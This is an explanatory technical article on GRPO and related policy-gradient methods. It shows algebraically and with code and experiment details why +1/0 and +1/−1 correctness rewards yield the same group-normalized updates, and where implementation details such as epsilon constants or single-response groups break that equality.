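# When the choice between +1/0 and +1/−1 correctness rewards matters in group-normalized policy-gradient training

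## How does a right-or-wrong mark become a training update?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model responds to a prompt, such as a competition math problem, and a program called a checker compares its final answer with a known solution. The training code converts the result into a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models.

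Most designers give a correct response a reward of 1, but some give a wrong response 0 and others give it −1. Whether this choice affects the finished model depends on what the training algorithm does to the reward before using it to compute the update.

### The checker and the reward

A checker for mathematics can be very simple. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) defines it as a deterministic function of the prompt and the complete response that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had the model put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a rule could find it, and ran programming answers against test cases. It left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

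Each response gets a single mark, so a careful derivation with a slip in the last line scores the same as gibberish, and a lucky guess scores the same as a sound argument. A response can also be marked wrong because of its format. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a response that breaks the required answer format earns 0, the same as an incorrect one.

The number that goes with the mark is the correctness reward. Write $a$ for its value on a correct response and $b$ for its value on an incorrect one, with $a$ greater than $b$. These are the endpoints, and their difference $a-b$ is the reward gap: 1 for the +1/0 convention and 2 for +1/−1. In one line,

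$$r = b + (a-b)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, write the reward in this general form and note that $a$ is typically 1 while $b$ is 0 or −1.

If a correct answer earns reward $a$ and a wrong one earns $b$, a model that answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, its pass rate, has expected reward $b + (a-b)p$. This increases with $p$ whenever $a > b$, so expected reward ranks any two models the same way under +1/0 and +1/−1. If training with the two rewards produces different models, the cause must be how the algorithm estimates and scales its updates.

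### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning the model goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with parameters $\theta$. Training aims to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$, and for that it needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which $J$ grows fastest. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

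$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a computer can estimate it by sampling a few of them. For each sampled response, the computer finds the direction that would make the response more likely and multiplies it by the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that a positive multiplier makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A multiplier of zero leaves the response out of the sum. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time), so in this simplest form every token in the response gets the same multiplier. Using the reward itself as the multiplier gives raw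 REINFORCE, named after a method that Williams published in 1992.

With few samples the gradient estimate is noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward. The result, called the advantage, then multiplies the gradient in place of the raw reward. If the model solves a prompt nine times in ten, a failure is more informative than another correct answer. Yet under +1/0, raw REINFORCE gives the correct answer a weight of 1 and the failure a weight of 0. Subtracting a baseline of 0.9 changes these weights to 0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure.

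It may seem that subtracting a number must bias the update. It does not, and the reason takes two lines. For any constant $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=c\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

$$=c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=c\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Probabilities always sum to 1, so pushing all responses up in proportion to how often they occur has no net effect. Subtracting a baseline therefore changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its expected value.

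The argument needs two conditions. First, the baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the response being weighted. Second, the responses must come from the current policy ("on-policy"). If an older copy of the model generated them, the two factors of $\pi_\theta$ in the first line no longer cancel, and the sum may not be zero unless the code reweights the samples exactly.

### From the critic to the group

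For several years, the standard baseline for training language models came from a second network. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a critic alongside the policy to predict the expected reward from each point in a response, and a token's advantage measures how far the outcome departs from that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) raises two objections to using a critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to make accurate at every token, because usually only the last token of a response receives a reward.

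The replacement that *DeepSeekMath* introduced is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and lets them serve as each other's yardstick:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Group normalization centres each reward by subtracting the group's mean, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The original GRPO experiments used groups of 64 and took their rewards from a learned reward model, which scores answers on a continuous scale. *DeepSeek-R1* kept the formula but used groups of 16 and replaced the reward model with rule-based checking for mathematics and code.

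GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, which stops the update once a response has become much more or much less probable than it was under the policy that produced it. Clipping acts on the ratio of new to old probability. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not limit the size of the advantage. The reward enters the main term of the GRPO objective only through the advantage $A_i$, and the KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model, is a separate term. The endpoints therefore affect the update only through the advantages.

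In a group of eight responses with two correct, +1/0 rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25\times 0.75}\approx 0.43$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43\approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.43\approx -0.58$. The two positive advantages cancel the six negative ones when summed, because the mean was subtracted from every reward.

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. (The fraction is then 0/0, so implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Uniform groups like these are common. Plyusov and colleagues give the probability of a mixed group as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. For a pass rate of 0.9 and a group of eight, this is about 57 per cent, so more than four groups in ten would contribute nothing.

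### Other ways to compute the advantage

GRPO has close relatives whose differences matter for the choice of endpoints. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) advocated for language models, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the *other* responses in its group. A baseline must not depend on the response being scored, so RLOO leaves that response's own reward out of the mean. The practical difference is small. Lambert shows that the RLOO advantage is exactly $G/(G-1)$ times the centred reward, a factor of 8/7 in the example above.

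*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to dividing by the group's standard deviation, because this weights questions differently depending on how evenly the group splits between right and wrong answers. The paper describes this as a difficulty bias. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group's mean reward but skips the division.

Batch-standardized methods compute the mean and standard deviation across responses to many prompts. *REINFORCE++* (2025) normalizes over the whole training batch and argues that with a batch of around a thousand, both statistics become nearly constant. *Absolute Zero* (2025), which trains a model on problems that it sets itself, uses the plain version, subtracting the batch mean from the reward and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Every correct response in the batch then gets the same advantage, whether its prompt was easy or hard, and a group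 whose responses are all correct or all wrong still produces an update.

PPO with a critic is also still in use. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it with settings that reduce each token's advantage to the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token, then normalizes the advantages over the batch.

The last column of the table applies each rule to the same group of eight, with two correct responses and +1/0 rewards.

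| Estimator | Subtracts from the reward | Divides by | Advantage of a correct / wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw REINFORCE | nothing | nothing | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| RLOO | mean of the other responses in the group | nothing | 0.86 / −0.29 |
| Dr. GRPO | group mean | nothing | 0.75 / −0.25 |
| GRPO | group mean | group standard deviation | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| Batch-standardized | batch mean | batch standard deviation | 1.00 / −1.00, if half the batch is correct |
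| PPO with a critic | critic's prediction | nothing, or batch standard deviation after batch centring | 0.75 / −0.25, if the critic predicts 0.25 and no batch step follows |

### What numbers do people use?

Published recipes use different rewards for correct and incorrect answers. *DeepSeek-R1* trains with GRPO and gives a mathematics answer 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University built on GRPO, gives 1 and −1 and then applies the same group normalization. *Tulu 3* uses PPO and gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Its developers chose the 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. Hu and colleagues also use PPO, but with rewards of 1 and 0, so their reward gap is a tenth of *Tulu 3*'s.

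Papers that use the same algorithm can also choose different reward values. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* adopts DAPO's method, including its clipping bounds and its practice of discarding uniform groups, but scores responses 1 or 0. The field has not converged since. *Credit Where It is Due* (2026), on models that reason about images as well as text, defines its reward as +1 or −1 and uses it to present both PPO and GRPO. In a single paper, Wang and colleagues introduce GRPO with rewards of +1 and −1, later write a search agent's reward as 1 or 0, and apply the same advantage formula to both.

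GRPO penalizes a wrong answer that earns a reward of 0 whenever the group also contains a correct answer. Like most of the algorithms above, it doesn't use the raw reward as the multiplier. In the group of eight, each wrong answer received −0.58 because its reward of 0 was below the group's average. A designer may prefer −1 in the belief that 0 ignores a wrong answer while −1 teaches the model to avoid it. This is true for a single sample in raw REINFORCE, where a multiplier of 0 removes the wrong response from the update and a multiplier of −1 lowers its probability. The designer may also expect −1 to penalize wrong answers more than 0 does under GRPO.

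## Why do +1/0 and +1/−1 give the same GRPO update?

GRPO penalizes a wrong answer equally whether its reward is 0 or −1. Changing the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1 lowers the group's average reward and doubles the gap between right and wrong answers. Group normalization subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so neither change affects the gradient.

### Shifting and stretching a group's rewards

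Take a group of $G$ responses whose rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ are not all equal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Replace each reward by $r_i'=\alpha r_i+\beta$, where $\alpha$ is greater than 0. This is a positive affine change: $\alpha$ stretches the rewards and $\beta$ shifts them. The new mean is $\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta$, so the distance of each reward from the mean becomes

$$r_i'-\mu'=(\alpha r_i+\beta)-(\alpha\mu+\beta)=\alpha(r_i-\mu).$$

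The shift is already gone. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, so it grows by a factor of $\alpha$ too, and

$$A_i'=\frac{\alpha(r_i-\mu)}{\alpha\sigma}=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}=A_i.$$

Setting $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=-1$ turns +1/0 into +1/−1, since a reward of 1 stays at 1 and a reward of 0 becomes −1. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this proof with the same two numbers while discussing whether a failure should receive zero or a negative reward when training a language model to imitate online shoppers. It addresses a concern from other kinds of reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a reward at every step and adding a constant to each reward can encourage it to prolong an episode or end it early. Here a response gets one reward regardless of its length, so the constant is the same for long and short responses,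 and subtracting the mean removes it.

The affine argument uses only arithmetic on the rewards of one group, so it holds for every group, including one sampled from an older copy of the model. It also holds whether the code computes the standard deviation by dividing by $G$ or by $G-1$, since $\alpha$ factors out of both formulas. The earlier argument for baselines is weaker because subtracting a baseline preserves the gradient only on average, and only if the responses come from the current policy.

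### Any two endpoints will do

For correctness rewards the result is stronger, because a straight line passes through any two points. Suppose one designer uses endpoints $a$ and $b$ and another uses $a'$ and $b'$. Setting

$$\alpha=\frac{a'-b'}{a-b},\qquad \beta=b'-\alpha b$$

turns the first pair into the second, and $\alpha$ is positive because both reward gaps are. So every pair of endpoints with the correct answer on top is a positive affine change of every other pair. A designer could pay 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or even −1 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one, and GRPO would compute the same advantages.

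It is easy to write those advantages down. Let $\hat p$ be the share of correct responses in the group. The mean reward is $b+(a-b)\hat p$, so a correct response lies $(a-b)(1-\hat p)$ above the mean and a wrong one lies $(a-b)\hat p$ below it. The variance is

$$\hat p\,(a-b)^2(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\hat p)\,(a-b)^2\hat p^2=(a-b)^2\,\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

Dividing the distances by the square root of the variance gives

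$$A^+=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}},\qquad A^-=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}.$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the lower endpoint $b$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward gap $a-b$. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive these formulas from rewards of 1 and 0. Wang and colleagues use rewards of +1 and −1 and get $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$ and $-\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ count the correct and wrong responses. These values are the same because $\hat p=n^+/G$.

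The table works through a group of eight responses with three correct.

| Rewards | Group mean | Correct minus mean | Wrong minus mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.484 | +1.291 / −0.775 |
| +1 / −1 | −0.25 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.968 | +1.291 / −0.775 |
| 10 / 0 | 3.75 | 6.25 | −3.75 | 4.841 | +1.291 / −0.775 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice makes no difference as long as the rewards keep their relative ranking. That is correct for two reward values, but when there are three or more, two schemes can rank the responses identically and still produce different advantages.

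Group normalization removes the effect of the endpoints, but a checker error still changes the update. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same grader score fixed groups of responses twice on open-ended tasks. Where the two scores for a response differed, the difference affected the advantages of the whole group, because all the responses share one mean and one standard deviation. The same happens with right-or-wrong marks. If the checker mistakenly accepts a fourth response in the group of eight, $\hat p$ rises to one half and the advantages become +1 and −1. The advantages of the three responses that really were correct shrink by almost a quarter, and the four still marked wrong get a larger penalty.

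### From the advantage to the parameters

Equal advantages would not guarantee equal training if the rewards entered the loss somewhere else. For one group, the main term of the GRPO objective is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its $t$-th token under the current policy divided by the probability under the policy that generated it. The barred $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio after clipping, which confines it to the band from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Besides the advantages, the formula contains only probability ratios and lengths, which do not depend on how many points the designer awards.

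The choice of endpoints doesn't affect clipping, which treats good and bad responses differently based on the sign of the advantage, because all pairs of endpoints give the same advantages. Li and colleagues show that the term inside the sum equals $A\min(\rho,1+\epsilon)$ when the advantage is positive and $A\max(\rho,1-\epsilon)$ when it is negative. Raising the probability of a token in a good response therefore stops increasing this term once the probability has risen by the factor $1+\epsilon$, and lowering the probability of a token in a bad response stops increasing it once the probability has fallen by the factor $1-\epsilon$.

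Length averaging doesn't make the two rewards differ either, for the same reason. In the group of eight, each token in a wrong 500-token response has a weight of −0.775/500, and each token in a wrong 50-token response has ten times that weight. This imbalance may be objectionable, but it comes from the averaging and is equally large under +1/0 and +1/−1.

The equality extends from one update to a whole training run. Suppose two runs start from the same parameters with the same random seeds, one with +1/0 and one with +1/−1. In the first step, they sample the same responses and the checker marks the same ones correct, so the advantages and gradients agree. The optimizer then makes the same update in both runs, and the second step starts from identical models. The same argument applies to every later step, so both runs end with the same model. This ignores rounding and the tiny constant that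 implementations add to the denominator.

### Does −1 punish a wrong answer more than 0?

In GRPO, an answer's reward and advantage can differ in sign. A wrong answer with reward 0 still gets a negative advantage in a group with both right and wrong answers, such as the −0.775 in the table. If all eight answers are wrong, each gets an advantage of zero even when its reward is −1, because the group mean is also −1.

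The size of the penalty depends on how many of the other responses are correct. If one response in eight is correct, each of the seven wrong ones gets an advantage of −0.378. If seven are correct, the single wrong one gets −2.646, seven times as much. A mistake on a prompt the model nearly always solves therefore gets a far larger penalty than a mistake on a hard prompt, whatever the value of $b$.

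A designer can't shift the overall balance toward punishment either. Multiplying each advantage by the share of responses that receive it gives

$$\hat p\,A^+=(1-\hat p)\,|A^-|=\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)},$$

so correct and wrong responses always carry equal total weight. In the example, $3\times1.291$ and $5\times0.775$ both come to about 3.87. Li and colleagues use this to rewrite the objective as the average clipped ratio of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. That factor is the standard deviation of the group's marks when correct counts as 1 and wrong as 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds its account of all three algorithms on it. It is largest when half the group is correct and falls to zero as the group becomes uniform.

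Changing these weights requires changing the advantage formula rather than the rewards. Wang and colleagues do this because they think GRPO gives lucky guesses too much credit. A lone correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.87$, while a correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. Their replacement gives every correct response the same constant $c$ and every wrong response $-c\,n^+/n^-$, so the advantages in a group sum to zero. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks to 36.6 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent for GRPO.

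The confusion about signs also appears in the research literature. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2025) studies what a model learns from its wrong answers alone, with rewards of +1 and −1. When the paper extends its analysis from REINFORCE to GRPO, it says that the GRPO advantage "retains the raw reward's sign". With +1/−1 rewards, this is true in every mixed group but false in uniform groups, where the advantage is zero. It also fails for other reward values such as +1/0, where a wrong answer in a mixed group has a reward of 0 but a negative advantage. The error has little effect on the paper's argument, because the paper uses +1/−1 throughout and uniform groups drop out of the update. But a designer who treated the claim as a general rule would wrongly conclude that GRPO doesn't penalize wrong answers when their reward is 0.

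Zhu and colleagues also propose a training method that multiplies the reward for correct answers by 0.1 and leaves the reward for wrong ones at −1, so that the model learns mostly from its mistakes. The method builds on REINFORCE, which uses the reward itself as the multiplier. A designer could easily make the mistake of carrying it over to GRPO, where rewards of 0.1 and −1 give the same update as +1/−1 because $a$ is still greater than $b$.

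Some designers may choose −1 for the sake of prompts that the model almost never solves, reasoning that a string of failures should at least teach it what to avoid. Under group normalization, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) notes, those failures teach nothing unless another attempt in the group succeeds. Large groups help less than one might hope. For a pass rate of one in ten thousand, *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that about 98.7 per cent of groups of 128 responses produce no update. In nearly all of those groups the model has failed 128 times, and a reward of −1 for each failure leaves every advantage at zero. (Measuring rewards against a fixed reference instead of the group mean would change this.)

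The order of the endpoints does matter. If $\alpha$ is negative, the standard deviation grows by $|\alpha|$, because a standard deviation can't be negative, and every advantage changes sign:

$$A_i'=\frac{\alpha}{|\alpha|}\,A_i=-A_i.$$

A programmer who swaps the two rewards, or loses a minus sign, therefore trains the model to give wrong answers. This happens at full strength even when the gap between the rewards is small. Giving correct answers 0.001 and wrong answers 0 trains the model toward correct answers at full strength, and swapping those values trains it away from them just as strongly.

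### Paying more for some prompts

The proof used one group at a time, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may differ from one prompt to the next. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states that GRPO advantages stay the same under any positive affine change in each group, with a separate scale and shift for every group. A training set can therefore combine mathematics problems rewarded 1/0 with programming problems rewarded +1/−1 without converting them to a common scale.

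Dividing by the group's standard deviation also means that a designer can't prioritize some problems by scaling up their rewards. Suppose a designer wants the model to concentrate on hard problems, so the reward is 10 for solving a hard problem and 1 for solving an easy one. All responses to a given prompt share the same scale, so the division removes it, and the model trains exactly as if the reward were 1 for every problem.

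Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, ran into this with a weighting that they had derived from theory. They wanted to optimize pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a prompt succeeds. They prove that ordinary training with a KL penalty reaches the best policy for this goal if the designer multiplies each prompt's reward by

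$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1},$$

where $p^*$ is the pass rate of that best policy on the prompt. For $k=4$ the multiplier is 2.916 at $p^*=0.1$ and 0.004 at $p^*=0.9$, so the harder prompt should count 729 times as much. If the training code multiplies the rewards and then applies group normalization, both prompts end up with a multiplier of 1.

To fix this, they normalize the rewards first and then multiply the advantages. Scaling an advantage by a positive number scales its clipped term by the same number, so each prompt's contribution to the gradient changes by exactly the intended factor, even with clipping. Matrenok and colleagues also point out that centring the rewards without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the effect of the original multiplier.

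Lin and colleagues show how much such a weight can help. They train agents to answer questions about very large photographs by zooming in. An agent can often guess the answer from common sense, so they ask the same question about up to three versions of a photograph, edited so that each version has a different correct answer. Their method gives the responses to one version more weight when the agent also answers the other versions correctly. All the responses to one version share this weight, so dividing by each group's standard deviation would cancel it. They divide by a single scale for the whole batch instead. On their own benchmark, at the highest image resolution, the agent trained with the weight answered all versions correctly in 63.3 per cent of the sets, compared with 58.7 per cent for an agent trained the same way without it.

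### What does GRPO maximize?

If correct answers get reward $a$ and incorrect answers get $b$, the expected reward for a prompt with pass rate $p$ is $b+(a-b)p$, so doubling the gap $a-b$ doubles its gradient. But the quantity that GRPO increases does not depend on $a$ or $b$.

To find it, imagine a group so large that its mean and standard deviation equal their theoretical values, $b+(a-b)p$ and $(a-b)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage is then $(c-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the expected update for on-policy responses, before clipping and length averaging, is

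$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{c-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big].$$

The first equality follows from two facts in the derivation of the policy gradient: the average of $c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the gradient of the pass rate, and the average of a constant times $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is zero. The second equality is the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the result as a proposition for rewards of 1 and 0, and *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) gives much the same short derivation. For general reward values, the only extra step is to cancel $a-b$.

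The arcsine objective weights improvements in pass rate differently from expected reward. Raising a pass rate from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the arcsine objective by about 0.20, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 1 increases the objective by about 0.64. Expected reward increases by the same amount in all three cases. So dividing by the standard deviation changes what the model learns first, even though the choice of endpoints does not.

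The rescaling need not change the final policy. The arcsine objective rises whenever the pass rate rises, so the best policy is the same, although the path to it may differ. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes this for a closely related objective. Davis and Recht observe that, for a single prompt, maximizing any increasing function of the pass rate is the same problem. With many prompts, a model may have to trade one prompt's pass rate against another's, and Davis and Recht find it hard to predict what the rescaling does in practice. They see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain pass rate.

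Real groups are small, and Davis and Recht also give the exact objective for a group of any size. Suppose $s$ of the other $G-1$ responses are correct. If the remaining response is correct too, the group has $s+1$ correct responses, and if it is wrong the group has $s$. Write $\varphi_s$ for the difference between the advantages that the response receives in these two cases. The slope of the objective at pass rate $p$ is the average of $\varphi_s$ over the possible values of $s$:

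$$h_G'(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}\varphi_s\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

Each $\varphi_s$ comes from the closed-form advantages, which are zero for uniform groups, so this objective does not depend on the reward endpoints either. It is much less steep than the arcsine for very hard prompts. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, the arcsine has a slope of about 10, while the objective for groups of eight has a slope of about 2.6, because more than nine in ten such groups are entirely wrong and contribute nothing. For groups of two, the slope is exactly 1 at every pass rate, so GRPO with two responses per prompt maximizes the pass rate itself.

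## Does the equality hold in running code and in experiments?

In running code, +1/0 and +1/−1 rewards give almost the same GRPO update. They differ slightly because the code adds a constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Measurements on stored responses agree with the algebra, but one training comparison found that the choice between the two reward schemes had a large effect under batch-level normalization, where the algebra also implies no effect.

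### The constant in the denominator

Most code divides by $\sigma+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. (This is not the $\epsilon$ that sets the clipping band.) Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and write $s=\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ for the standard deviation of those marks. The advantage becomes

$$A=\frac{(a-b)(c-\hat p)}{(a-b)\,s+\epsilon}=\frac{c-\hat p}{s+\epsilon/(a-b)}.$$

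Shifting both rewards still has no effect, because only the gap $a-b$ appears. But the gap no longer cancels completely. Moving from +1/0 to +1/−1 doubles the gap, which has the same effect as halving $\epsilon$.

The table shows how far the constant shrinks the advantages in a group of eight with three correct responses.

| Rewards | Reward gap | Reduction with $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ | Reduction with $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ |
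|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 | 2 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| 0.001 / 0 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.00001 / 0 | 0.00001 | 17% | 95% |

With the larger constant, the +1/0 and +1/−1 conventions differ by about one part in ten thousand. Rewards of 0.001 and 0 give a training signal about a sixth weaker than under the exact formula. The constant is therefore negligible when the gap between rewards is near 1, but it matters when a designer scales rewards down to very small numbers.

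The constant shrinks every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it slightly changes the size of that group's contribution to the gradient but not its direction. Advantages shrink more in groups where most responses are correct or most are incorrect, because $s$ is smaller there. With one correct response in 64 and a constant of $10^{-4}$, the advantages under the two conventions differ by about 0.04%.

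verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, sets the constant to $10^{-6}$ by default. So do NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* module and ModelScope's *grpo_advantage module* for its Trinity library. With this value, +1/0 and +1/−1 differ by about one part in a million in the group of eight. The formula in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* has no constant at all, so a user of that library would need to look at the code of the installed version to find the value.

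The choice of standard deviation formula has a much larger effect on the advantages. The sum of squared deviations can be divided by $G$ (the population formula) or by $G-1$ (the sample formula). verl uses the sample formula, which gives advantages of +1.208 and −0.725 in the example, compared with +1.291 and −0.775 under the population formula. The sample formula makes advantages about 6 per cent smaller for groups of eight and 29 per cent smaller for groups of two. This reduction is the same for +1/0 and +1/−1, so it can't create a difference between them. But someone who compares +1/0 in one library with +1/−1 in another could easily mistake a difference in formula for an effect of the reward values.

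All of this assumes the code divides by the group's standard deviation, which users can turn off. verl has a switch for it, and the *REINFORCE++* page in the documentation for ms-swift, another training library, lists group (the default), batch and none as settings for reward scaling. Hugging Face warns that without the division, the size of the update depends directly on the raw reward scale.

### Groups of one and rounding errors

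verl makes an exception when a group contains a single response. The response has nothing to be compared with, so the code sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, and the raw reward passes through as the advantage. A wrong answer then gets an advantage of 0 under +1/0 and about −1 under +1/−1. The user has selected GRPO, but for this group the code runs raw REINFORCE, and the choice of endpoints matters a great deal. This could happen by accident if someone sets the number of responses per prompt to one, or if a filter removes all but one response from a group before the code computes the advantages.

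Rounding is a smaller concern. Converting +1/0 rewards to +1/−1 means doubling them and subtracting 1. Doubling a binary floating-point number changes only its exponent, so it adds no rounding error. Subtracting 1 can add some, but in a group of eight the means and the distances from them are multiples of one eighth, which single precision stores exactly. With other group sizes, the two schemes may differ in about the seventh digit.

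Uniform groups need more care because their advantages are 0/0 in exact arithmetic. With rewards of 0, 1 or −1, the computer calculates the sum and mean of a uniform group without rounding error, so every advantage is exactly zero. A reward such as 0.1 has no exact binary form. Adding eight copies of it in sequence in single precision and dividing by eight gives a mean that is too high by about 7 billionths. If the standard deviation has the same error, dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation would give all eight responses an advantage of −1, a full-sized penalty caused only by rounding. Adding a constant of $10^{-6}$ to the denominator changes this advantage to about −0.007. NVIDIA's code instead leaves out groups whose standard deviation is zero, though an exact test for zero would miss a group in which rounding has left a tiny spread.

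The claim that shifts cancel also fails when a shift is so large that rounding erases the difference between the two rewards. In single precision, 100,000,001 and 100,000,000 are stored as the same number, so using them as the rewards for correct and incorrect answers would make every group uniform, and the model would learn nothing. No one is likely to choose such values.

### Does scale cancel during training?

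A training experiment in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how strongly dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a change of scale. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated, text-based household tasks. An agent received 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a small reward at each step for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward could supply most of the variation in reward within the group. The prediction reward's coefficient should then cancel for the same reason the reward gap does.

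Wang set the coefficient to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest measured advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 in magnitude, with no trend across the tenfold range. They could be this large because the code normalized up to 200 individual steps together. All three runs collapsed, ending with success rates of 1 per cent or less. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of an agent trained without the prediction reward.

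This is evidence about rescaling a reward, not about changing the values assigned to right and wrong answers. The cancellation was also only approximate, since it required the spread of the prediction reward to be much larger than both the constant in the denominator and the spread of a separate penalty for invalid actions. Still, the effect appeared in a full training system, where multiplying a reward by a tenth to make it gentler left the advantages about the same size.

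### A check on stored responses

Huang and colleagues tested positive affine changes more directly, on the open-ended tasks where they had studied disagreements between two scorings. They froze groups of responses and snapshots of the model so that only the rewards could vary. They then replaced each reward $r$ with $\alpha r+\beta$, recomputed the advantages and parameter updates, and measured the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors, which is 1 when the directions match.

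| Change to the rewards | Cosine of advantages | Cosine of updates |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5r-1$ | 0.9998 | 0.9996 |
| $r$ (no change) | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| $2r+1$ | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| $3r-2$ | 0.9997 | 0.9995 |

Their method also decides which groups to train on, and none of these decisions changed. The second row left the rewards unchanged, so it shows that repeating the calculation gives the same answer but doesn't test the invariance. The rewards were graded scores rather than right-or-wrong marks, so the check covers a more general case than the choice between +1/0 and +1/−1.

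The cosines are very close to 1, but not as close as they should be. A cosine of 0.9997 is an angle of about 1.4 degrees. The constant in the denominator can't produce an angle, since it shrinks all of a group's advantages by the same factor. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical tolerance, but ordinary single-precision rounding would leave an angle thousands of times smaller. Storing rewards in a format with only two or three significant digits might explain the larger angle.

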